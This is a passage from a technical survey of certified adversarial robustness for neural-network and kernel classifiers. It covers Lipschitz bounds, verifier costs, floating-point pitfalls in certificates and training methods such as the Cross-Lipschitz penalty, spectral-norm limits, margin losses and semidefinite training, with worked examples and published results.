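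The solving time depends mainly on how many units can switch within the allowed perturbations, since the others need no b. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, about 298 of the 500 units in a one-hidden-layer network might switch, and the solver took 312 seconds per image on average. A convolutional network with 48,064 units had only about 312 such units and took 46 seconds. For the smaller network, the solver proved that at least 14.4% of test images were misclassified or vulnerable, compared with 11.5% found by a gradient attack, but it left another 16% undecided with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

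L2 perturbations are harder for this method because the norm makes the program quadratic. Croce and colleagues gave the solver two minutes per image and dropped it for L2 because it nearly always ran out of time. None of these ReLU verifiers applies directly to Gaussian kernel classifiers, so the gaps for those classifiers are measured using only attacks.

### Reporting certified accuracy as a curve

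It is best to plot both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack against ε. The certified curve starts at the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, and never rises as ε grows. The true robust accuracy lies between the two curves, and the vertical gap at each ε is the share of images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is meaningful only if both are measured at the same ε. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 62.1% at ε = 0.14 and an accuracy under AutoAttack of only 51.8% at ε = 0.5. These figures don't contradict each other, because the attack uses a larger ε.

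A mean certified radius is a poor substitute for the curve. Consider three made-up classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes, with wrong answers counted as radius 0:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean radius | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with radius 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Right on 60% of images, with radius 1.5 | 60% | 0.9 | 60% | 60% |
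| Always answers class 1 | 50% | infinite | 50% | 50% |

The useless classifier has the highest mean. The mean equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, so a few easy images with very large radii can outweigh many failures. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for certificates based on majority votes over noisy copies of the input. They also found that the training methods they examined raised the average while making the networks worse on hard images.

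### Rounding error

The proofs behind all these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers, for which the certified radius is exact in theory. For more than half of the inputs to randomly generated classifiers, they found a perturbation that changed the decision even though its computed norm was no larger than the computed radius. When they required the true norm to be within the radius, the attack succeeded less often but still worked. Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin et al. recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

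Rounding inside the network can also make certificates false. For ordinarily trained networks in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reports false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same networks had false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009. The danger is greater if the weights come from someone else, who could deliberately amplify the rounding error. Adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect from the scores does this, while hardly changing the network in exact arithmetic. An MNIST network altered in this way kept 98.3% accuracy, and an attack refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates at ε = 0.3.

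The remedy is to subtract a proven bound on the rounding error from the margin before certifying. This lowered certified accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2% for the unaltered MNIST network, but from 36.0% to 17.0% for a CIFAR-10 network. Measuring the actual error with a higher-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

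## Training a one-hidden-layer network for a small Lipschitz constant

Ordinary training rewards a larger margin even if the margin grew only because the scores became steeper. To increase the certified radii, training must also control the slope. It can penalise the slope at the training points, limit the norms of the weight matrices, require a margin proportional to the Lipschitz bound, or include the semidefinite bound in the training objective.

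### The Cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko penalise the differences between score gradients. For n training points and K classes, their Cross-Lipschitz penalty is

Ω(f) = (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²,

where i runs over the training points and l and m over the classes. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λΩ(f). For their MNIST networks they tried values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.001. Adding the same function to every score changes neither term, so the penalty doesn't rule out any classifier merely because its scores share a steep component.

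The double sum over classes has a simpler form. Write g_l for ∇f_l(x_i) and expand each square:

‖g_l − g_m‖² = ‖g_l‖² + ‖g_m‖² − 2⟨g_l, g_m⟩.

Over all K² pairs, the first two terms each add up to K Σ_l ‖g_l‖², and the inner products add up to ‖Σ_l g_l‖². Therefore

Σ_l Σ_m ‖g_l − g_m‖² = 2K Σ_l ‖g_l‖² − 2‖Σ_l g_l‖².

With ten classes, we need only ten gradients per image instead of 45 differences. For a one-hidden-layer network, substituting g_l = Σ_r w_lr σ′(⟨u_r, x_i⟩) u_r gives

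Ω(f) = (2/(nK²)) Σ_r Σ_s [K Σ_l w_lr w_ls − (Σ_l w_lr)(Σ_l w_ls)] ⟨u_r, u_s⟩ Σ_i σ′(⟨u_r, x_i⟩) σ′(⟨u_s, x_i⟩).

The formula printed in the paper is missing a factor of K inside the square brackets, as the linear classifier with weights (3, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 3) shows. Its squared gradient norms add up to 23 and the squared norm of the summed gradients is 25, so the formula with K gives 2 × 3 × 23 − 2 × 25 = 88. The differences between pairs of gradients have squared norms 1, 25 and 18, which add up to 44, and the double sum counts each twice, which also gives 88. Without K the result would be −4, which is impossible for a sum of squares. Training with the printed formula could also lower the objective without limit by adding the same, increasingly steep function to every score, so the published experiments presumably used the correct formula.

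The activation function matters because the derivative of Ω with respect to the input weights contains σ″, which is zero for the ReLU everywhere except at the kink. Gradient descent on a ReLU network can therefore shrink the weights of the units that are on at a training point, but the gradient contains no information about the effect of switching a unit off there. Softplus avoids this problem because its second derivative is nonzero.

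### Why the certificate has to come afterwards

The penalty applies only at the training points, so a small value doesn't bound the slope anywhere else. Suppose two classes have training points at t = −1 and t = 1, and the score difference is tanh(at). The slope at both points is 0.42 with a = 1 and less than 0.0000001 with a = 10, so the penalty is smaller for the steeper function. The decision boundary is at t = 0 in both cases.

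At t = 1, increasing a from 1 to 10 reduces the radius certified with the global Lipschitz constant from 0.76 to 0.1, but slightly increases the radius certified with local constants, from 0.79 to 0.83. After training with this penalty, one should therefore compute the certificate with a local bound, separately for each test image.

Even at the training points, the penalty Ω is only a proxy for the certified radius. It averages over all pairs of classes, while the radius depends on the rival class with the smallest quotient. Also, halving all scores divides Ω by four but leaves every certified radius unchanged, and only the cross-entropy term stops training from shrinking the scores towards zero. λ therefore has to be tuned in trial runs.

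Croce and colleagues avoid the dependence on scale by penalising distances. They use the two distances from their test for ReLU networks: d_B, the distance from a training point to the nearest point where a hidden unit switches, and d_D, the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm, which they count as negative if the network misclassifies the point. Their penalty is

max{0, 1 − d_B/γ_B} + max{0, 1 − d_D/γ_D},

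so it vanishes once both distances exceed the chosen targets γ_B and γ_D. Multiplying the scores by a constant changes neither distance. In practice they average the first term over many switching points, beginning with those of the nearest 10% of hidden units and ending with 2%, because moving only the nearest one at each step would be slow.

The two MNIST networks mentioned earlier, which had the same attack distance of 1.69, were trained with different penalties: one with the full penalty and the other with only the d_D term. Adding the d_B term roughly doubled the average certified radius, but the test error rose from 0.93% to 1.51%.

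### A Cross-Lipschitz network under a tighter verifier

Croce and colleagues also tested networks trained with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty on MNIST. They measured the robust error, the share of test images the network misclassifies either as they are or after some perturbation of norm at most ε. They bounded it from below with a gradient attack and from above with a convex relaxation by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which is tighter than Hein and Andriushchenko's own certificate.

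The table compares the Cross-Lipschitz network that had the best upper bound with other networks. All of them have one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The appendix gives no ε for the Cross-Lipschitz result, but the competing results beside it are the ones for ε = 0.3.

| Training method | Test error | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.73% | 9.7% | 66.3% |
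| Adversarial training | 1.15% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 1.38% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Distance penalty | 2.40% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Distance penalty with adversarial training | 1.77% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 1.19% | 2.4% | 5.2% |

Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images produced by an attack, resisted the attack about as well as the Cross-Lipschitz penalty did. But the verifier left more than twice as many images uncertified for the adversarially trained network, so flattening the scores with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty made the network easier to verify as well as more robust. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty also beat the newer distance penalty in all three columns when the distance penalty was used without adversarial training.

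Wong and Kolter's method did best, but it had an advantage in this comparison because it trains the network to minimise a loss computed from the same relaxation used for the upper bounds.

### Limiting the layer norms

A hard limit on the spectral norms of the weight matrices gives a valid global Lipschitz constant before training begins. If the input-weight matrix U and the output-weight matrix both have spectral norm at most 1, the whole score vector has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Every image then has a certified radius of at least margin/√2, without computing a local bound.

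Brau and colleagues describe several ways to impose such a limit. The loosest penalizes the difference between UᵀU and the identity matrix, as in Parseval networks. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value s of U into s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Many steps after each weight update would make U practically orthogonal, but training usually allows only a few, so the limit holds only approximately.

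A stricter method trains an unconstrained matrix θ and uses U = Φ(θ) in the network, where Φ always produces a matrix of norm at most 1. Dividing θ by its spectral norm does this, but it shrinks every direction by the same factor. If the singular values of θ are 10 and 1, those of U are 1 and 0.1, so the network can hardly use the weaker direction. The map θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) instead sets every singular value to 1, but it requires computing an inverse matrix square root.

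A cheaper map, called AOL, divides column i of θ by the square root of

D_i = Σ_j |(θᵀθ)_ij|.

To see why this works, let D be the diagonal matrix of these sums. In each row of D − θᵀθ, the diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖θz‖₂² ≤ zᵀDz for every vector z, which means θD^(−1/2) has norm at most 1. Unlike power iteration, this calculation can't underestimate the norm by stopping too early. With any of these maps, one can compute U once after training and store it, so predictions take no longer than in an ordinary network.

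### Activations that don't waste the norm

Limiting the layer norms prevents a ReLU network from representing some useful functions. As shown earlier, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network needs a product bound of 2 to represent |x₁|, so with a limit of 1 it can only reach half the slope, |x₁|/2.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proposed a different activation, GroupSort, which divides the hidden units into groups and sorts the values within each group in descending order. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the norm of the hidden layer, while a ReLU sets every negative value to zero.

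With groups of two, |x₁| fits within the limit exactly. The input weights (1/√2, 0) and (−1/√2, 0) form a matrix of spectral norm 1. The two hidden values are x₁/√2 and −x₁/√2, and sorting turns them into |x₁|/√2 and −|x₁|/√2. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, which also have norm 1, combine these into |x₁|. For the classifier |x₁| − 1 at the point (3, 0), the product bound certifies the full distance of 2, compared with 1 for the ReLU version.

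The same paper proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate every function that meets the Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses a limit on a different norm of the weight matrices and doesn't carry over directly to the L2 norm. The proof also takes maxima and minima of whole networks, which requires extra layers, so it doesn't cover networks with a single hidden layer.

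ReLU networks can avoid the restriction if each layer also passes on its input. One such residual layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any θ and b. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it gives x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, at full slope. In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any scalar function that has such a constant. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding result for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs.

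The local and semidefinite bounds described earlier do not apply as stated to a network with a sorting activation, because they assume that each unit's output depends only on its own input.

### Demanding a margin in proportion to the constant

Tsuzuku and colleagues change the loss instead of constraining the weights. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the score vector, certifying a radius of at least c at a training point with true class y requires the score of y to exceed every other score by at least √2 cL. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, adds √2 cL to the score of every class except y and then computes the usual cross-entropy. After this adjustment, y has the highest score only if its original margin was larger than √2 cL.

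They also give a version with a separate constant for each rival, which suits a one-hidden-layer network. It adds

c ‖U‖ ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

to the score of class j, where w_j is the vector of output weights of class j. The added amount depends on the weights, so gradient descent can lower the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing the norms.

The three-class linear classifier shows what c does. Its scores are 6, 4 and 1, and the constants for the two lower-scoring classes are 1 and 5.

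| Required radius c | Scores after the addition | Loss | Loss if all weights double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 4, 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 6, 4.5, 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 6, 5, 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 11 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Class 3 ties with the correct class at c = 1, which is the certified radius of this input. Doubling the weights doubles both the scores and the Lipschitz constants, so the certified radius stays the same. The doubling lowers the loss when the radius exceeds c and raises it when the radius is well below c. Training therefore can't satisfy the requirement just by enlarging the scores, as it can with ordinary cross-entropy. Tsuzuku and colleagues interpret their method as maximising the number of training points whose certified radius is greater than c.

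Because c is a distance in the input space, it is easier to choose than the λ of the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. If c is too large for the data, however, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but cannot distinguish the classes.

During training, one round of power iteration per step keeps the estimate of each norm up to date, since the weights change little between steps. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch. The estimate of the norm may be slightly too low, so the final certificate needs an accurate value.

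Their measurements show how much training on the bound could help. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, they compared the product bound with the steepest gradients they could find. The product bound was about 40 times the estimated global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one, so almost all the looseness came from multiplying the layer norms rather than from using a global constant. These ratios are estimates, because a search can miss the steepest gradient. The looseness may also be smaller in one-hidden-layer networks, which have fewer norms to multiply.

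Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss with the same aim, max{0, √2 Lε − margin}, which is zero when the point has a certified radius of at least ε. Leino and colleagues instead give the network an extra class whose score is the second-highest class score plus √2 Lε. An image is certified at radius ε exactly when this extra class doesn't have the highest score, so the ordinary classification loss can train the network directly for certified robustness.

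### Temperature and the trade-off with accuracy

Many of these losses also divide the scores by a temperature t before computing the cross-entropy. If the network's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, this has the same effect on the loss as raising the limit to 1/t. Chiron and colleagues therefore drop the temperature and vary the limit L. The limit used during training affects which function the network learns, whereas rescaling the scores after training changes no certified radius.

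An 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 for several values of L. Shallow networks use the same loss, so the mechanism should also apply to them, but the numerical results will differ.

| Limit L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.14 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
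| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising the limit above L = 4 improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. Lowering it from 4 to 1 made the network worse in every column, although Chiron and colleagues describe a trade-off across the whole range.

The slope of the cross-entropy probably explains both ends of the table. With two classes and margin m, the loss falls as the margin grows, at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). If the score difference rises at the full rate L, an image at distance 0.2 from the boundary has a margin of 0.2L. At L = 1 the margin is 0.2 and the factor is 0.45, close to the 0.5 for an image on the boundary. Images that are already safe then influence training nearly as much as misclassified ones, and mistakes left uncorrected lower certified accuracy too. At L = 128 the margin is 25.6 and the factor is practically zero, so moving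 the boundary further away barely reduces the loss.

At L = 128, the attack at ε = 0.5 failed on almost a third of the images, although the certificate covered less than 1% even at ε = 0.14. Part of the loss of certified accuracy therefore comes from the certificate, not the network.

Chiron and colleagues also propose a way to choose L automatically, called LiST. It aims for calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% probability, for example, are right about 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the factor T such that dividing the scores by T gives the best probabilities on held-out images, then replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is greater than 1 and the limit becomes tighter. Starting values between 0.01 and 10 all led to nearly the same limit, about 35 on CIFAR-10.

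However, calibration doesn't select the most robust network, so getting large certified radii still requires a loss that targets them. At that limit, clean accuracy was 86.6%. The paper's main comparison gives a certified accuracy of 34.5% at ε = 0.14, averaged over three runs, but a later table gives 25.8% for the same setting. Requiring an additional margin of 3 in the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%.

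### Training on the semidefinite bound

A network trained under a limit on the product bound pays for slope that it doesn't have, as the |x₁| example shows. The semidefinite bound is exact for that example, so using it in training wouldn't exclude the function. For a network with a single output f, the objective is

½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + βρ subject to H ⪯ 0.

Here y_i is the target value for x_i, √ρ is the Lipschitz bound, β sets the strength of the regularisation, and H is the matrix given earlier.

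During training, the weights vary together with the multipliers, and the constraint is no longer convex because H contains the product TU of the multiplier matrix and the input weights. Pauli and colleagues, who found the counterexample to the coupled multipliers, also proposed a training method for the valid bound. As Yin and Lesage-Landry describe it, the method first trains a network with weight decay and solves for its multipliers. With the multipliers fixed, H is linear in the weights and ρ.

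The ADMM algorithm then splits the problem in two. It keeps two copies of the weights, fitting one to the data and making the other satisfy the matrix inequality, while penalizing the difference between them. It can update the multipliers between rounds. The method works for networks of any depth and with several outputs. However, fitting the data is still a non-convex problem, so ADMM may not converge. It also adds settings that need tuning.

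Yin and Lesage-Landry make the fitting step convex too, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The products of output and input weights and the kinks of the ReLU are what make it non-convex, so they hold both the output weights and the activation pattern fixed. The pattern records which hidden units are on at which training points. Let s_ir be 1 if unit r is on at x_i and 0 if it is off. Then

f(x_i) = Σ_r a_r s_ir ⟨u_r, x_i⟩,

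which is linear in the input weights. The pattern stays the same as long as

(2s_ir − 1) ⟨u_r, x_i⟩ ≥ 0 for every i and r,

and these constraints are linear as well. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network by any method. Record its activation pattern and the signs and sizes of its output weights.
2. Hold all the weights fixed and solve the semidefinite program for the smallest ρ and the multipliers that go with it.
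3. Hold the multipliers, the output weights and the pattern fixed. Solve for the input weights and the ρ that minimise the objective.
4. Return to step 2 with the new input weights.

Each step's solution is still allowed in the next step, so the objective never rises and its values converge. The limit may not be the global minimum, because no unit can switch on or off at a training point and the output weights keep their initial values.

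A network with a single hidden unit shows why the multipliers need updating. With output weight a, input weights u and multiplier λ, the matrix inequality reduces to

ρ ≥ λ² ‖u‖₂² / (2λ − a²), with λ > a²/2.

The best choice is λ = a², which gives the exact constant ρ = a²‖u‖₂². With λ = 2a², the smallest allowed ρ is a third too large, so step 3 would penalise the unit too heavily. If λ is a²/2 or less, no ρ satisfies the inequality unless u is zero, so output weights that are too large for the fixed multipliers can make the problem unsolvable. Yin and Lesage-Landry avoid this by taking the output weights and the multipliers from the same trained network.

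### Results of semidefinite training

Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the procedure only on regression tasks, using networks with 100 hidden units and ten trials per data set. Four of the data sets come from a public collection, and the fifth, rastrigin, is a synthetic function with many local minima. The table shows the average change in the objective from the ADMM network the procedure started with. The last column shows a variant that uses a random half of the activation patterns.

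| Data set | All patterns | Half of the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| servo | −5.9% | +27.2% |
| machine | −7.5% | +10.3% |
| solar | −3.7% | +4.0% |
| rastrigin | −3.9% | +109.5% |
| wine | −5.6% | +101.8% |

With all the patterns, the objective could not rise, so only the size of the decrease is informative, and it is modest. The table also doesn't separate the prediction error from ρ, so it doesn't show how much the Lipschitz bound shrank. When Yin and Lesage-Landry applied the same idea to ordinary weight decay, with no Lipschitz term, the objective fell by 23.7% on servo and by 1.6% to 9.7% on the other data sets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better optimisation. The increases in the last column show how much the result depends on keeping every pattern of the trained network.

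They also measured test error under gradient attacks of size 0, 0.1 and 0.2. For eight combinations of data set and starting method, their networks alone had the lowest median error at all three sizes. These included all three starting methods on the machine data set, but only one on servo. The Lipschitz bound guarantees that a perturbation of norm ε changes a regression network's prediction by at most √ρ ε.

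The construction could extend to classifiers, because with the activation pattern and output weights fixed, every score is linear in the input weights and cross-entropy is convex in the scores. Each pair of classes would need its own multipliers and matrix inequality. The size of the problem is a bigger obstacle. With 60,000 MNIST images and 1,024 hidden units, keeping the pattern fixed takes about 61 million linear constraints, plus 45 matrix inequalities with 1,809 rows each. For image classifiers of this size, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty and the margin losses are much more practical.

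### Deep networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Limits on the layer norms now work at a far larger scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with one and two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They kept the weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying them at each training step by an orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrix, and corrected the accumulated error once per pass through the data. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the larger network reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at ε = 0.14. A second network of the same size, trained for ε = 1, reached a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. Accuracy was still rising with network size, but on CIFAR-10 they needed extra generated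 images to keep certified accuracy from falling as the networks grew.

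## Training a kernel classifier for a small Lipschitz constant

Training a kernel classifier with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The only trainable parameters are the coefficients a_ji, and once the kernel is fixed, the scores and their gradients are both linear in those coefficients. In a network, the score gradient contains products of output weights and input weights, which make the penalty non-convex.

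### Why the penalty is convex

Take two classes l and m, and let b_r = a_lr − a_mr be the coefficients of the score difference g = f_l − f_m. Its gradient at a training point x_i is Σ_r b_r ∇k(x_r, x_i), where ∇ refers to the second argument of the kernel. Therefore

Σ_i ‖∇g(x_i)‖₂² = Σ_r Σ_s b_r b_s Q_rs, with Q_rs = Σ_i ⟨∇k(x_r, x_i), ∇k(x_s, x_i)⟩.

The left-hand side is never negative, and a quadratic form that is never negative is convex. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty adds up these sums over all pairs of classes and divides by nK², so it is convex too. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores and hence in the coefficients. Any minimum of the combined objective is therefore a global one. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for it with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. (Their printed formula has an extra summation index, which would multiply the penalty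 by n and change the meaning of λ.)

The matrix Q is the same for every pair of classes, so it needs computing only once. For the Gaussian kernel of width σ,

Q_rs = (1/σ⁴) Σ_i ⟨x_r − x_i, x_s − x_i⟩ k(x_r, x_i) k(x_s, x_i).

Expanding the inner product reduces this to three products of n by n matrices. With 60,000 MNIST images, each product takes about 2 × 10^14 multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. Storing Q in 32-bit numbers takes 14 gigabytes.

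The global minimum is that of the training objective, which is only a proxy for the certified radius. It is also specific to one kernel width, and the problem is not convex in the width.

### Comparison with the RKHS-norm penalty

The usual penalty, the squared RKHS norm, is also a convex quadratic form, with the kernel matrix in place of Q. Adding the same function to every score doesn't change the decisions or the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, but it can increase the squared norm. The norm also bounds the slope at every input by ‖g‖/σ, while the Cross-Lipschitz penalty measures slopes only at the training points.

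This last difference matters more for kernels than for networks, because a Gaussian kernel has zero gradient at its centre. Suppose two training points p and q are at distance 2, and the classifier is the multiple of k(p, x) − k(q, x) that equals 1 at p and −1 at q. The decision boundary is then at distance 1 from each point for any kernel width.

| Kernel width σ | Slope at p and q | Steepest slope | Squared RKHS norm | Radius certified by the norm |
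|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.40 | 2.31 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 6.07 | 2.00 | 0.07 |

Both penalties are lower for narrow kernels, but the certified radius shrinks almost in proportion to the width σ, so neither penalty can be used to choose σ. Hein and Andriushchenko chose it by classification error. For a large certified radius, it would make more sense to compute the radii for several widths on held-out images.

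### The 2017 results on MNIST

Hein and Andriushchenko trained Gaussian kernel classifiers on all 60,000 training images, with four widths and four values of λ for each penalty. They label the norm-penalised classifier "K-SVM", but all the classifiers minimise cross-entropy, so the results differ only because of the penalty and its settings. The table gives their figures for the best settings, and the last column is the mean attack distance divided by the mean certified radius.

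| Penalty | Test error | Mean attack distance | Mean certified radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 | 65 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 | 33 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 | 69 |

The two penalties gave almost the same test error. The Cross-Lipschitz classifier had a 63% larger mean attack distance, but the norm-penalised classifier had a 29% larger mean certified radius. These results don't establish which is more robust, because they only bound the true mean distance, which lies between 0.045 and 3.12 for the Cross-Lipschitz classifier and between 0.058 and 1.91 for the norm-penalised one.

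The certificate is more likely than the attack to explain the gaps of 33 and 69 times. When Hein and Andriushchenko used the same attack on their networks, they found the two kinds of bound "not too far away" from each other, so the attack alone is unlikely to produce such large gaps. Their kernel bound, however, discards most of the cancellation between coefficients of opposite sign.

The norm penalty probably limits this damage. If it has the form λ Σ_j ‖f_j‖², setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

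a_ji = (t_ji − p_j(x_i)) / (2λn),

where t_ji is 1 if x_i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise, and p_j(x_i) is the probability that softmax assigns to class j. No coefficient can exceed 1/(2λn) in size, and f_j has positive coefficients only on images of class j. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty imposes no such pattern. Its solution may therefore contain large coefficients of both signs on neighbouring images, and these nearly cancel in the classifier but not in the bound. Hein and Andriushchenko did not report the coefficients, so this explanation is untested.

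The attack may also have contributed. It follows a linear approximation at the original image, and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty flattens the scores around the training images, where that approximation may predict the boundary poorly. On one image of a 1, however, the large attack distance was plausible. The norm-penalised classifier changed its prediction to 7 after a perturbation of norm 1.2. The Cross-Lipschitz classifier changed its prediction to 8 only after a perturbation of norm 3.5, which left the image between a 1 and an 8.

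The results in the row without a penalty depend on when the optimiser stopped, because the objective has no minimum. A Gaussian kernel classifier can fit any scores at distinct training images, so it can always lower the cross-entropy further by enlarging the scores.

### A limit on the slope at sampled points

Cranko and colleagues minimise a hinge loss plus the usual norm penalty, and they limit the slope to at most L instead of penalising it. The simplest way to include this limit is to require ‖∇f(w)‖₂ ≤ L at many sample points w. Each constraint is convex because the gradient is linear in the coefficients, but the slope may exceed L between the sample points.

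Their alternative limits the sampled version of the eigenvalue bound described earlier. With V for the gradients at the sample points and M for the kernel matrix there, the constraint is

largest eigenvalue of VᵀM⁻¹V ≤ L².

This limits the spectral norm of M^(−1/2)V, a matrix that is linear in the coefficients, so the constraint is convex. It replaces all the separate gradient constraints with one. The training procedure adds sample points where they are needed:

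1. Draw 15 random sample points.
2. Train the classifier with the constraint at the current points.
3. Search for the input with the steepest gradient, using L-BFGS from 10 random starting points, and add the results to the sample.
4. Return to step 2 until the steepest slope found is below L.

In a test on 400 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 with L = 3, choosing points by this search took far fewer samples than choosing them at random. Combining the search with the eigenvalue constraint was the most efficient approach. It eventually pushed the slope slightly below 3 because the eigenvalue overestimates the slope.

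For Gaussian kernels, Cranko and colleagues prefer the variant that estimates only the diagonal entries of the matrix. This constraint need not be convex, although they say it is. With two training points and sample points far from both, the diagonal estimates are close to zero and the constraint reduces to a limit on |b_1 b_2|. Coefficients (t, 0) and (0, t) then satisfy it for large t, but their midpoint (t/2, t/2) does not. Using the exact diagonal from the closed form given earlier makes the constraint convex.

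### Worst-case risk over nearby distributions

Cranko and colleagues also give a statistical reason for limiting the Lipschitz constant. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x with the correct label held fixed, and let μ be the distribution of inputs. The transport distance from μ to another distribution ν is the smallest average distance by which one must move the probability to turn μ into ν. Their theorem implies that for every ν within transport distance r,

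average loss under ν ≤ average loss under μ + r · Lip(ℓ),

where Lip(ℓ) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. The inequality is easy to see. Moving an input from x to x′ raises its loss by at most Lip(ℓ) ‖x′ − x‖₂, and the average of ‖x′ − x‖₂ is at most r. Minimising the right-hand side therefore limits the worst average loss over a whole set of distributions.

It is harder to establish when the two sides are equal. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) had already shown that familiar regularised methods minimise exactly such a worst-case loss if the labels can't change, with the radius r setting the strength of the regularisation. Cranko and colleagues prove equality for any loss that is convex in the input and has a finite Lipschitz constant, whatever the distribution.

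A one-dimensional example shows why convexity is enough. Let ℓ(x) = max{0, 1 − x}, and suppose every input equals 2, so the loss is zero. The Lipschitz constant is 1 and the right-hand side is r. Moving a small share p of the probability a distance r/p to the left gives an average distance of r. Each moved input then has a loss of r/p − 1, so the average loss is r − p. As p shrinks, this approaches r, so no smaller bound would hold.

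For a loss that isn't convex, the gap depends on its convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it. If we write ℓ* for the envelope, the gap is at most

r · Lip(ℓ) − max{0, r · Lip(ℓ*) − average of (ℓ − ℓ*) under μ}.

This formula is of little use for the Gaussian kernel. A Gaussian kernel classifier has bounded scores and therefore a bounded loss, and a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space must be constant. Hence Lip(ℓ*) = 0, and the formula bounds the gap only by the entire regularisation term. The inequality still holds, but the condition for equality fails unless the loss is constant.

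A second theorem connects this to adversarial examples. If an attacker can move each input by at most r, the average loss is no larger than the worst case over distributions within transport distance r. In the example with all inputs at 2, an attacker with r = 0.5 causes no loss, while the worst-case distribution causes a loss of 0.5 because it concentrates the movement on a few inputs. Both quantities are averages, so neither theorem gives a certified radius for a single input.

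Cranko and colleagues checked the combined gap on the same kind of random kernel functions they used to compare Lipschitz bounds. The regularised loss was close to the loss under a gradient attack of norm at most 3. But σ was again about 10, and a kernel that wide is nearly linear over a distance of 3. Their trained MNIST classifier has σ = 2, so its gap could be much wider.

### Experiments with the slope limit

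The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were 512 features from a residual network, and the attacker changed these features instead of the pixels. The comparison models were two Parseval networks, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. One used ReLU and the other used a sorting activation. Every model had the same limit of L = 100.

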